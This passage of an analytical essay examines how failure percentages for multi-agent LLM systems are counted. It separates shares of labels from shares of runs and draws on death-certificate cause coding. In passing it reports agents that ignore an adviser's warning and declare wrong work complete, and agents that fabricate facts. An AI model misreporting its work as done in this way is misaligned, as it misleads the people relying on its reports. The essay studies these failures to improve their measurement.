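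MAST has five modes for design, six for misalignment and three for verification. Its published category percentages count every mode separately, so one run can contribute as many as six labels to misalignment but at most three to verification. Dividing each total by its number of modes would not correct for this, because some modes describe distinct events and others nearly duplicate each other.

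### What MAST's percentages count

The main chart in the second version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* gives 41.8% for design, 36.9% for misalignment and 21.3% for verification. Its caption describes these figures as "how frequently each failure mode and category appeared" in more than 200 traces, which a reader could easily take to mean the percentage of traces with each kind of failure.

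But the three figures add up to 100%, and each is the sum of the percentages for its modes. Neither would normally be true of shares of runs. Those would add up to more than 100% if many runs had failures in several categories, and a category's share would be smaller than the sum of its modes' shares whenever one run had two of those modes.

The chart almost certainly shows shares of labels, with about three labels per trace. All 14 percentages correspond to whole numbers of labels out of 601, such as 103 for step repetition (17.14%) and one for the rarest mode (0.17%), and no smaller total fits them all. With one root cause per trace, the total would have been about 200, and fractional counting would have produced halves and thirds. The percentages would add up to 100% under any of the three methods, so their sum doesn't show which one was used.

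In the same version, a diagram of the research method includes what appears to be an older copy of the chart, probably from the paper's first version. Its percentages fit a total of 382 labels in the same way.

| Source | Total labels | Design | Misalignment | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older chart, probably version 1 | 382 | 37.2% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Version 2 | 601 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 21.3% |
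| Version 3 | Unknown | 44.2% | 32.3% | 23.5% |

The third version's figures are also shares of labels. *Maat* (Elina, 2026), a paper on checking the data that agents pass to one another, accurately cites them as "category shares" but does not specify what they are shares of.

Verification fell from 31.4% of the labels in the older chart to 21.3% in version 2, even though the number of verification labels rose slightly, from 120 to 128. Its share shrank because design labels rose from 142 to 251 and misalignment labels from 120 to 222. The lower percentage is therefore not evidence that agents had become better at checking their work.

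A rate per trace would be a better comparison, but the number of traces behind the older chart is uncertain. If the older chart covers the 150 traces the researchers used to develop the taxonomy, and version 2 covers 200, verification labels fell from 0.80 to 0.64 per trace, a drop of 20%. Their share of all labels fell by 32%.

Version 3 covers about eight times as many traces as version 2 and includes additional models, so its smaller shifts may reflect a different mix of runs. Runs with many labels have more influence in this version too. When percentages are calculated as shares of all labels, an average ChatDev run with CodeLlama counts about as much as four MetaGPT runs with Qwen.

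### From labels to runs

For a single failure mode, anyone who knows the average number of labels per run can convert a share of labels into a share of runs:

share of runs = share of labels × labels per run

This works because a run can have at most one label for each mode, so the number of labels for a mode is also the number of runs with it. In the ten-run example, where each category originally had one mode, verification had 43.5% of the labels and there were 2.3 labels per run. Multiplying the two gives 100%, which is correct because all ten runs had the verification label.

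Step repetition accounted for 17.14% of the labels in version 2. If there were exactly 200 traces, the average was 3.005 labels per trace, and 51.5% of the traces had step repetition. Someone who read the published 17.14% as a share of traces would think it was only about one in six. The share of traces with step repetition would be somewhat lower than 51.5% if there were more than 200 traces.

The same calculation fails for a category with several modes. Design had 41.77% of the labels, and 41.77% × 3.005 is 125.5%, which can't be a share of traces. It is the average number of design labels per trace, 1.26, written as a percentage. A trace with both step repetition and a broken requirement has two design labels but counts as one trace with a design failure.

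The mode totals do set limits. A category must occur in at least as many traces as its most frequent mode, and it can't occur in more traces than it has labels, or in more than all of them. Again assuming 200 traces, the limits for version 2 are:

| Category | Labels per trace | Lowest possible share of traces | Highest possible share of traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1.26 | 52% | 100% |
| Misalignment | 1.11 | 42% | 100% |
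| Verification | 0.64 | 24% | 64% |

These ranges overlap so much that the published percentages don't establish which category affected the most traces. Verification has the smallest share of labels, but it could still affect the most traces if no trace had more than one verification mode and the design and misalignment labels were each concentrated in as few traces as possible. Ruling this out requires the labels for individual traces.

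### Symptoms and origins in the same runs

Wang and colleagues recorded both MAST modes and origins for the same 95 failed runs. Their counts for the ten most frequent modes add up to 274 labels. The four rarest modes can add only a few more, because the average was 2.9 labels per run.

| MAST category | Labels | Share of labels | Possible share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 94 | 34% | 52% to 99% |
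| Misalignment | 70 | 26% | 45% to 74% |
| Verification | 110 | 40% | 46% to 100% |

Verification has the most labels here but the fewest in versions 2 and 3 of MAST. Modes 3.2 (no or incomplete verification) and 3.3 (incorrect verification) each occur in 44 runs (46%). Premature termination, the category's other mode, occurs in 22.

Verification's lead may depend on how MAST divides the category. Modes 3.2 and 3.3 are hard to tell apart. Claude, which annotated the runs, marked each mode in 44 runs and could mark both in the same run. If it marked both in the same 44 runs, merging the modes would remove 44 labels and reduce verification's share from 40% to 29%, behind design at 41%. If it never marked both in one run, merging them would leave the percentages unchanged. The published totals fit either case, because two separate sets of 44 runs would fit within the 95 runs.

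The origins give a very different picture.

| Phase in which the fault entered | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the task | 13 | 14% |
| Planning | 24 | 25% |
| Carrying out a step | 34 | 36% |
| Reading and recording a result | 10 | 11% |
| Verifying and deciding | 9 | 9% |
| Recovering from a problem | 4 | 4% |
| Ending the run | 1 | 1% |

Modes 3.2 and 3.3, the two about checking, each occur in 44 runs, but only nine faults entered while agents were verifying or deciding. In runs with mode 3.2, the failure most often began with a wrong decision (15), a fabrication (14) or a misread observation (8). Wrong decisions and fabrications were also the most common origins in runs with mode 3.3.

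Part of the difference arises because MAST's modes describe what went wrong, while the phases describe when a fault entered the run. The verification phase is also broader than MAST's verification category, because it includes judging how much progress the team has made. If an orchestrator wrongly decides to continue, the fault could originate in this phase without fitting any of MAST's three verification modes well.

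The word "specification" is also confusing because it refers to two different problems. Mode 1.1, disobey task specification, occurs in 52% of the runs, but only 4% have what Wang and colleagues call a "specification" origin, meaning that the brief was defective from the start.

In 10 of the 13 runs that went wrong during set-up, a CaptainAgent manager gave its group a garbled or substituted version of the task. This could be called bad specification, because the group never received the real question, or bad communication, because the manager had received it but didn't pass it on accurately. The drop from 52% to 4% therefore reflects both a change in the counting rule and a change in what the categories mean.

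Another set of labels from the same study separates the two effects. For each run, Claude listed every type of control that would have observed the fault and reached the affected state, then chose the most direct one as primary. The runs, annotator and vocabulary are the same, so only the counting rule differs. Claude assigned 353 labels in total, or 3.7 per run.

| Control | Share of runs | Share of labels | Share of primary choices |
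|---|---|---|---|
| An independent judge | 74% | 20% | 12% |
| A task contract fixed at the start | 67% | 18% | 18% |
| Re-checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 12% | 18% |
| A rule for stalled runs and stopping | 40% | 11% | 15% |
| Recording the source of each stored fact | 38% | 10% | 21% |
| Human review | 33% | 9% | 0% |

The independent judge ranks first by share of runs but fifth by primary choices, while recording sources goes from fifth to first. Human review would have reached a third of the runs but was not the most direct control in any of them.

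The reversal makes sense because a judge that reads evidence the agents ignored can catch many kinds of error, so it appears on most lists. A rule against storing facts without a source is narrower, but it is the most direct way to stop a fabricated fact. MAST's verification modes resemble the judge, since a missed check can accompany almost any earlier mistake. The control figures are judgements about what would have helped, and Wang and colleagues did not rerun the systems with any of the controls. That uncertainty applies to every column, however, and the change in order comes only from the counting method.

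### Presence labels and primary labels

*Ask Your Advisor* uses both kinds of coding with MAST's own failure modes. In its experiments, a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, does the work and can get advice from a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper compares several ways to decide when to consult the adviser, including ARIA, a controller that learned from earlier runs when advice was worth its cost.

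Gemini 3.1 Pro also labelled more than 1,600 failed runs. It marked every MAST mode that occurred in a run and chose one as primary, which the paper describes as the dominant reason for the failure. Choosing a primary mode is close to root-cause coding, although the dominant reason may not be the earliest fault. The percentages exclude failed runs without a usable trace.

The following figures are for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix bugs in real software. Each row covers 150 attempts.

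| When the adviser helps | Successful runs | Failures with a verification mode as primary | Failures with mode 2.5 as primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18% | 86% | Not stated |
| When the orchestrator asks | 29% | 83% | 0% |
| At random moments | 28% | 68% | 16% |
| At fixed triggers | 41% | 46% | 47% |
| When ARIA decides | 48% | 34% | 58% |

Mode 2.5, "ignored other agent's input", here means that the working model received relevant advice and did not act on it. Judging by the primary labels, well-timed advice replaces a verification problem with a communication problem.

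The results look different when each run is labeled with every failure mode present. *Ask Your Advisor* describes these labels in words rather than percentages, and reports that verification failures remain common under all of the consultation rules. Ignored advice appears alongside them when something other than the working system decides when to consult. Many of the runs whose primary mode is ignored advice must therefore also have contained a verification failure.

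The human check of the labels suggests why. In every sampled run where the last consultation produced a warning that the work was off track, the working model received the warning, corrected nothing and declared the task complete. That behaviour fits both mode 2.5, because the model ignored another agent, and the verification category, because it approved work that was wrong.

A model with no adviser can submit the same faulty program, but it has no advice to ignore, so the annotator can only choose the verification failure. Some of the fall from 86% to 34% could therefore come from annotators choosing ignored advice as the primary label when there is an adviser, even if the model checks its work no better.

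The counts partly support both explanations. Verification was the primary mode in 70 failures under random consultation and 26 under ARIA, a drop of 44. But ARIA solved only about 30 more of the 150 attempts, so the extra successes can't account for the whole drop. Failures with ignored advice as the primary mode rose from about 16 to about 45.

The choice of primary mode is also least certain under ARIA, where it matters most. People agreed with the model's primary label in 35 of 40 sampled runs, including all ten without an adviser but only seven of the ten under ARIA. Ten runs are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but if ten of the roughly 45 ARIA failures attributed to ignored advice belonged under verification, verification would again be the larger group.

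An annotator looking for the origin of the failure might choose neither label. The advice often arrived just before the model submitted its work, when the program already contained the bug. The earliest fault would then be the bug itself, and the ignored advice and the poor check would be missed chances to correct it.

Failure percentages can also change a lot when success rates barely differ. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, ARIA and the fixed triggers both solved 34.7% of attempts. Verification was the primary failure mode in 53% of failures under ARIA and 82% under the fixed triggers. Each also solved 12 attempts that the other failed, so the percentages partly describe different runs. On a customer-service test, ARIA had only eight failures, so changing the primary label of one would change a category's percentage by 12.5 points.

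### Adding and comparing shares

Shares of labels can be added, but the sum is still a percentage of labels. MAST's 44.2% for design and 23.5% for verification add up to 67.7% of all labels. That doesn't mean that two-thirds of the runs failed because of design or verification, or that a system without those problems would have two-thirds fewer failed runs.

The ten-run example has a similar total, with design and verification making up 16 of the 23 labels, or 70%. The corresponding figures for runs vary widely:

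| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs with a design or verification label | 10 of 10 |
| Runs with a design or verification root cause | 7 of 10 |
| Runs with no other kind of label | 3 of 10 |

If a developer removed every design and verification failure but changed nothing else, seven of the runs would still contain a misalignment failure. Four of those seven had a design fault as their root cause, so some of them might now succeed, but the developer can't tell how many from the share of labels.

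Comparisons between studies can go wrong in a less obvious way when the percentages have different denominators. *Ask Your Advisor* reports that ignored input is much more common in its experiments (17.3%) than in MAST's data (1.9%). The 1.9% is a share of labels. *Ask Your Advisor* does not state the denominator of the 17.3%, but the surrounding figures are shares of failed runs, with each run counted under its primary mode, so the 17.3% probably is too.

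If so, the figures exaggerate the difference. With three labels per run, 1.9% of labels would be 5.7% of runs, and ignored input would be the primary mode in some or all of those runs. The ratio would then be at least three, but the published figures don't show its exact value.

The conclusion that ignored input was more common still holds. 1.9% of labels would equal 17.3% of runs only if MAST's runs averaged 9.1 labels each. Even ChatDev with CodeLlama, whose runs have unusually many labels, averages 8.0.

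## Recording both the root cause and everything else: lessons from death certificates

Statisticians who count causes of death face the same problem as researchers who count failures. Several diseases may contribute to one death, but a table that counts each death once needs a single cause for each. Statistical offices therefore record every condition on the death certificate, then select one by a fixed rule.

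### The certificate and the selection rule

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends a standard form for doctors who certify deaths. Part 1 is for the chain of events that led to death, in reverse order. The doctor writes the final condition on the first line, its cause on the next line, and so on. Part 2 is for other conditions that contributed to the death but weren't in the chain. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government agency, gives this example:

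| Part of the certificate | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part 1, first line | Multiple-organ failure |
| Part 1, second line | Cancer that had spread to the liver, bones and brain |
| Part 1, third line | Lung cancer |
| Part 2 | High blood pressure, diabetes, history of smoking |

The *underlying cause* is the disease or injury that started the chain, or the circumstances of a fatal accident or act of violence. An international conference chose it in 1948 as the cause to count in the main tables, according to WHO's *Cause of death*. In the example, the underlying cause is lung cancer. Smoking may well have caused the cancer, but the doctor listed it as a contributing condition.

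The doctor judges what led to what, but a coder selects the underlying cause. Under WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide*, the coder first gives every condition on the certificate a code, then looks for the starting point of the chain. The main steps are:

1. If the first condition on the lowest used line could have caused everything above it, choose that condition.
2. Otherwise, begin with the final condition and trace the first chain of causes back as far as it goes.
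3. If there is no such chain, choose the final condition itself.
4. If another condition on the certificate obviously caused the chosen one, switch to it.
5. If the chosen condition is vague, such as respiratory failure, and the certificate has a more specific one, ignore the vague one and start again.

Some of the results depend on a convention about the order of entries on a line. Suppose a doctor puts pneumonia on the first line, a hip fracture and heart failure on the second, and coronary atherosclerosis and a trip on a carpet on the third. The chain starts with the trip if the hip fracture is listed before heart failure, and with coronary atherosclerosis if heart failure is listed first.

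The coder may then have to replace the starting point with a related condition that is more useful for public health. If a certificate lists a heart attack due to coronary atherosclerosis, which was itself due to generalised atherosclerosis, the starting point is generalised atherosclerosis. But the statistics count the heart attack, the last event in the chain, as the underlying cause.

WHO acknowledges that some of its instructions may look medically wrong, but asks countries to follow them so their figures remain comparable. *Instructions for Classification of Underlying and Multiple Causes of Death* (2021), a manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes selection rules as "somewhat arbitrary".

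### One condition, two counts

WHO also wants countries to keep the codes for all the other conditions. Bishop, Sheehan and Gourley (2025), in *What Do Australians Die from?*, counted 605,878 causes on the certificates of 183,131 deaths registered in 2023. That is 3.3 per death, close to the 2.9 failure modes per run that Wang and colleagues found. AIHW's *How many deaths and how many causes?* reports that about 79% of the deaths had more than one cause and 24% had at least five.

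High blood pressure, or hypertension, shows how far the two counts can differ. The table gives percentages of all deaths registered in Australia in 2022. The first figure for hypertension is calculated from AIHW's finding that hypertension is involved in deaths 35 times as often as the underlying cause suggests.

| Condition | Underlying cause | Anywhere on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 10% | 20% |
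| Dementia | 9% | 18% |
| Hypertension | About 0.3% | 12% |

Australia registered about 191,000 deaths that year, so hypertension was the underlying cause of roughly 650 and appeared on the certificates of about 23,000. It is a minor cause of death by the first count but the third most common condition involved by the second. The larger number means that doctors and coroners thought hypertension played some part in those deaths, not that 23,000 people would have survived if their blood pressure had been normal.

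The count also depends on how the category is defined. *Causes of Death, Australia* (Australian Bureau of Statistics, 2026) lists 3,007 deaths in 2025 with "hypertensive diseases" as the underlying cause, more than four times the AIHW estimate for 2022. The bureau's own figures changed far less between 2020 and 2025, so AIHW probably defines the category more narrowly.

AIHW divides the rate of deaths where a condition is mentioned anywhere on the certificate by the rate of deaths where it is the underlying cause. A ratio of 1 means the condition is always the underlying cause when it appears, and a ratio of 2 means it is the underlying cause half the time. In AIHW's *Other ways of looking at multiple causes of death*, the ratio is close to 1 for most cancers, 2 for coronary heart disease and 5 for chronic kidney disease.

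Researchers could calculate the same ratio for failure categories. In the ten-run example from the previous section, design was marked in six runs and was the root cause in all six, so its ratio is 1. The ratio is 2.3 for misalignment (7 ÷ 3) and 10 for verification (10 ÷ 1). A high ratio means that a category often accompanies failure but is seldom chosen as the root cause.

Such a category can still be worth addressing. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was a direct consequence of the underlying cause in 6.2% of Australian deaths in 2022, but it isn't among the leading underlying causes. AIHW's *What most commonly causes death in Australia?* lists it among the complications that better care might prevent. A missed check in an agent run is similar because it usually follows another mistake, which the check might have stopped.

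Recording both codings does not guarantee that people use both. Bishop, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues note in *Quantifying cause-related mortality in Australia, incorporating multiple causes* that mortality indicators rarely include the additional causes.

### Accidents at several levels

Accident investigators also count one event in several categories. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) has four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. Suppose a charter company sets an unrealistic schedule, a supervisor assigns a tired pilot, and the pilot flies too low. The accident counts at all four levels. If every accident were like this, each level would apply to 100% of accidents and the percentages would add up to 400%.

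The US Federal Aviation Administration applied HFACS to 97 fatal or serious general aviation accidents in Alaska from 2004 to 2009. Skill-based errors, meaning slips in practised routines, were the most common causal factor, followed by violations, poor decisions and errors of perception. All four are unsafe acts, and one flight can include several. For example, a pilot who knowingly flies into prohibited weather and then loses control has committed both a violation and a skill-based error.

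### How far the comparison holds

Studies of agent runs could benefit from copying the division of work between doctor and coder. When an annotator both describes a run and picks its root cause, they may disagree with a colleague about what happened, or only about which event to choose. If annotators record the events separately, researchers can tell these disagreements apart and can later apply a different selection rule without rereading every trace. For death certificates, WHO provides a program, DORIS, that selects the underlying cause and displays each step.

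WHO does not allow certification software to prompt doctors with a list of diagnoses, because a list limits what they report. MAST's annotators choose from a list that has no mode for the content-filter crashes. It would be safer for them to describe each event in plain words before choosing a mode. WHO also recommends storing the doctor's exact wording beside the code. If the annotators' descriptions were stored the same way, researchers could recode old runs when a taxonomy changes.

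A fixed rule cannot make up for an incomplete record, because a coder cannot select a condition that the doctor wrongly left out. According to the CDC, diabetes appears on the death certificates of only about 40% of the people who had it, though some of these omissions may be correct, since a person can have diabetes and die of something unrelated. Thoroughness also varies. Deaths from external causes, such as accidents and poisonings, have an average of 5.4 recorded causes, partly because coroners investigate them in detail.

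Researchers can sometimes repeat an agent run with one fault removed, which they cannot do with a death. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step in a failed run, reruns the later steps and looks for replacements that turn the failure into a success. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses the same idea to define the decisive step, but only for runs that a single correction would have saved. The invoice run with March missing would have no decisive step if the team had no checker, whereas WHO's rule would always select a cause. The definition of a decisive step also assumes that somebody knows the ideal action at every step, which experts often disagree about.

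*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same agent take a step again and measures how much the distribution of outcomes changes. This doesn't test whether correcting the step would have prevented the failure. An agent that always makes the same mistake will repeat it, so the outcome won't change even if a correction would have made the run succeed.

For steps that interact, *Causal Agent Replay* estimates Shapley values, which average the effect of changing a step over every order in which the steps could be changed. If no other step matters, two faults get ½ each, whether the run needs both corrected to succeed or correcting either one is enough. A developer therefore can't tell from the values alone whether to fix both faults or just one. The method's validation also used synthetic cases with known causes, which provide weaker evidence about real failures.

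A replay may also hold fixed something that would have changed. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's replies in a conversation and then repeats the user's later messages unchanged. This isolates the effect of the reply, but a real user might have responded differently to the new reply.

### A record for a failed run

Some studies already keep parts of a combined record. Barke and colleagues list a run's failures in order before choosing a root cause, and *Ask Your Advisor* reports both all labels and a primary one. A fuller record would also include the causal links between events, as Part 1 of a death certificate does. For the invoice run with March missing, it could look like this:

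| Event | Step and agent | What happened | Due to | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, planner | Left out the clause about cancelled invoices | None | 2.4 |
| B | 3, coder | Did not ask what the status letters meant | None | 2.2 |
| C | 4, coder | Did not load the March file | None | 1.1 |
| D | 4, coder | Added up every row, including cancelled invoices | A, B | 1.1 |
| E | 5, checker | Approved the script because it ran | None | 3.2 |
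| F | 6, system | Gave the user a wrong total | C, D, E | None |

The annotator would add the passage that supports each label, such as the planner's message for mode 2.4. Mode 1.1 appears twice, but this run would count once in the percentage of runs with that mode.

Below the events, the record needs a primary label and the rule used to choose it. Under the Who&When rule, the primary label is 3.2. Under a rule limited to the mistakes that made the total wrong, the annotator would leave the primary label blank, mark "no single cause" and give the reason.

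Annotators should record "no single cause" separately from "cause unknown". In the invoice run, the annotator knows what went wrong and that one label cannot describe it. In a run that ends in a crash, the annotator may not know whether the team would otherwise have succeeded. If researchers have replayed the run, the record should also give the number of replays and the success rates with and without the correction.

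### Which labels answer which question

| Question | Labels to use |
|---|---|
| Where should a developer intervene first? | Primary labels, with the step and selection rule |
| How often does a weakness appear? | All labels, as a share of runs |
| Did a fix remove a symptom? | All labels before and after the fix, under the same rule |

The primary label is only a starting point for choosing a repair. A developer who can't stop a model from inventing facts may still be able to add a check that catches them. The full set of labels can show where such a check would help, and the developer can test it by replaying the run.

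Researchers can't tell from failed runs alone how often a weakness appears, so they also need to label successful runs. Death certificates have a similar limit. They cover only people who died, so researchers can't use them to count how many people live with hypertension.

Primary labels are a poor way to judge whether a fix removed a symptom, because the symptom can remain in a run while another label replaces it as primary, as may have happened with missed verification in *Ask Your Advisor*. Percentages of failed runs can also mislead, because a fix can change how many runs fail. Suppose 50 of 100 runs fail, and 20 of those failures include a missed check. If a better brief then prevents 25 of the other failures and changes nothing else, missed checks rise from 40% of failed runs (20 of 50) to 80% (20 of 25) but stay at 20% of all runs.

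### What to publish with the percentages

A report on failures should state:

- **The unit.** Does a label apply to a run, a step or an agent?
- **The denominator.** Are the percentages shares of failed runs, all runs or labels? AIHW notes beside its chart of causes that the percentages can add up to more than 100.
- **Labels per run.** Readers need the average to convert a mode's share of labels into a share of runs, and any upper limit on the number of labels.
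- **The selection rule.** The report should give its exact wording, say how annotators broke ties, and count the runs with no single cause.
- **The taxonomy version.** The Australian Bureau of Statistics revised its groups of leading causes in 2025, and MAST's first category has had two names. Readers need to know which definitions produced the figures.
- **A co-occurrence table.** This gives the number of runs in which each pair of categories appears.

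For the ten-run example, the co-occurrence table would be:

| | Design | Misalignment | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Design** | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| **Misalignment** | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| **Verification** | 6 | 7 | 10 |

The diagonal gives the number of runs in each category, and the other cells give the overlaps. Every run with a design or misalignment failure also had a verification failure. The category percentages alone show this only because all ten runs had a verification failure. With only three categories, researchers can also publish another short table with the number of runs for each of the eight possible combinations, which would show how many runs had all three failures.
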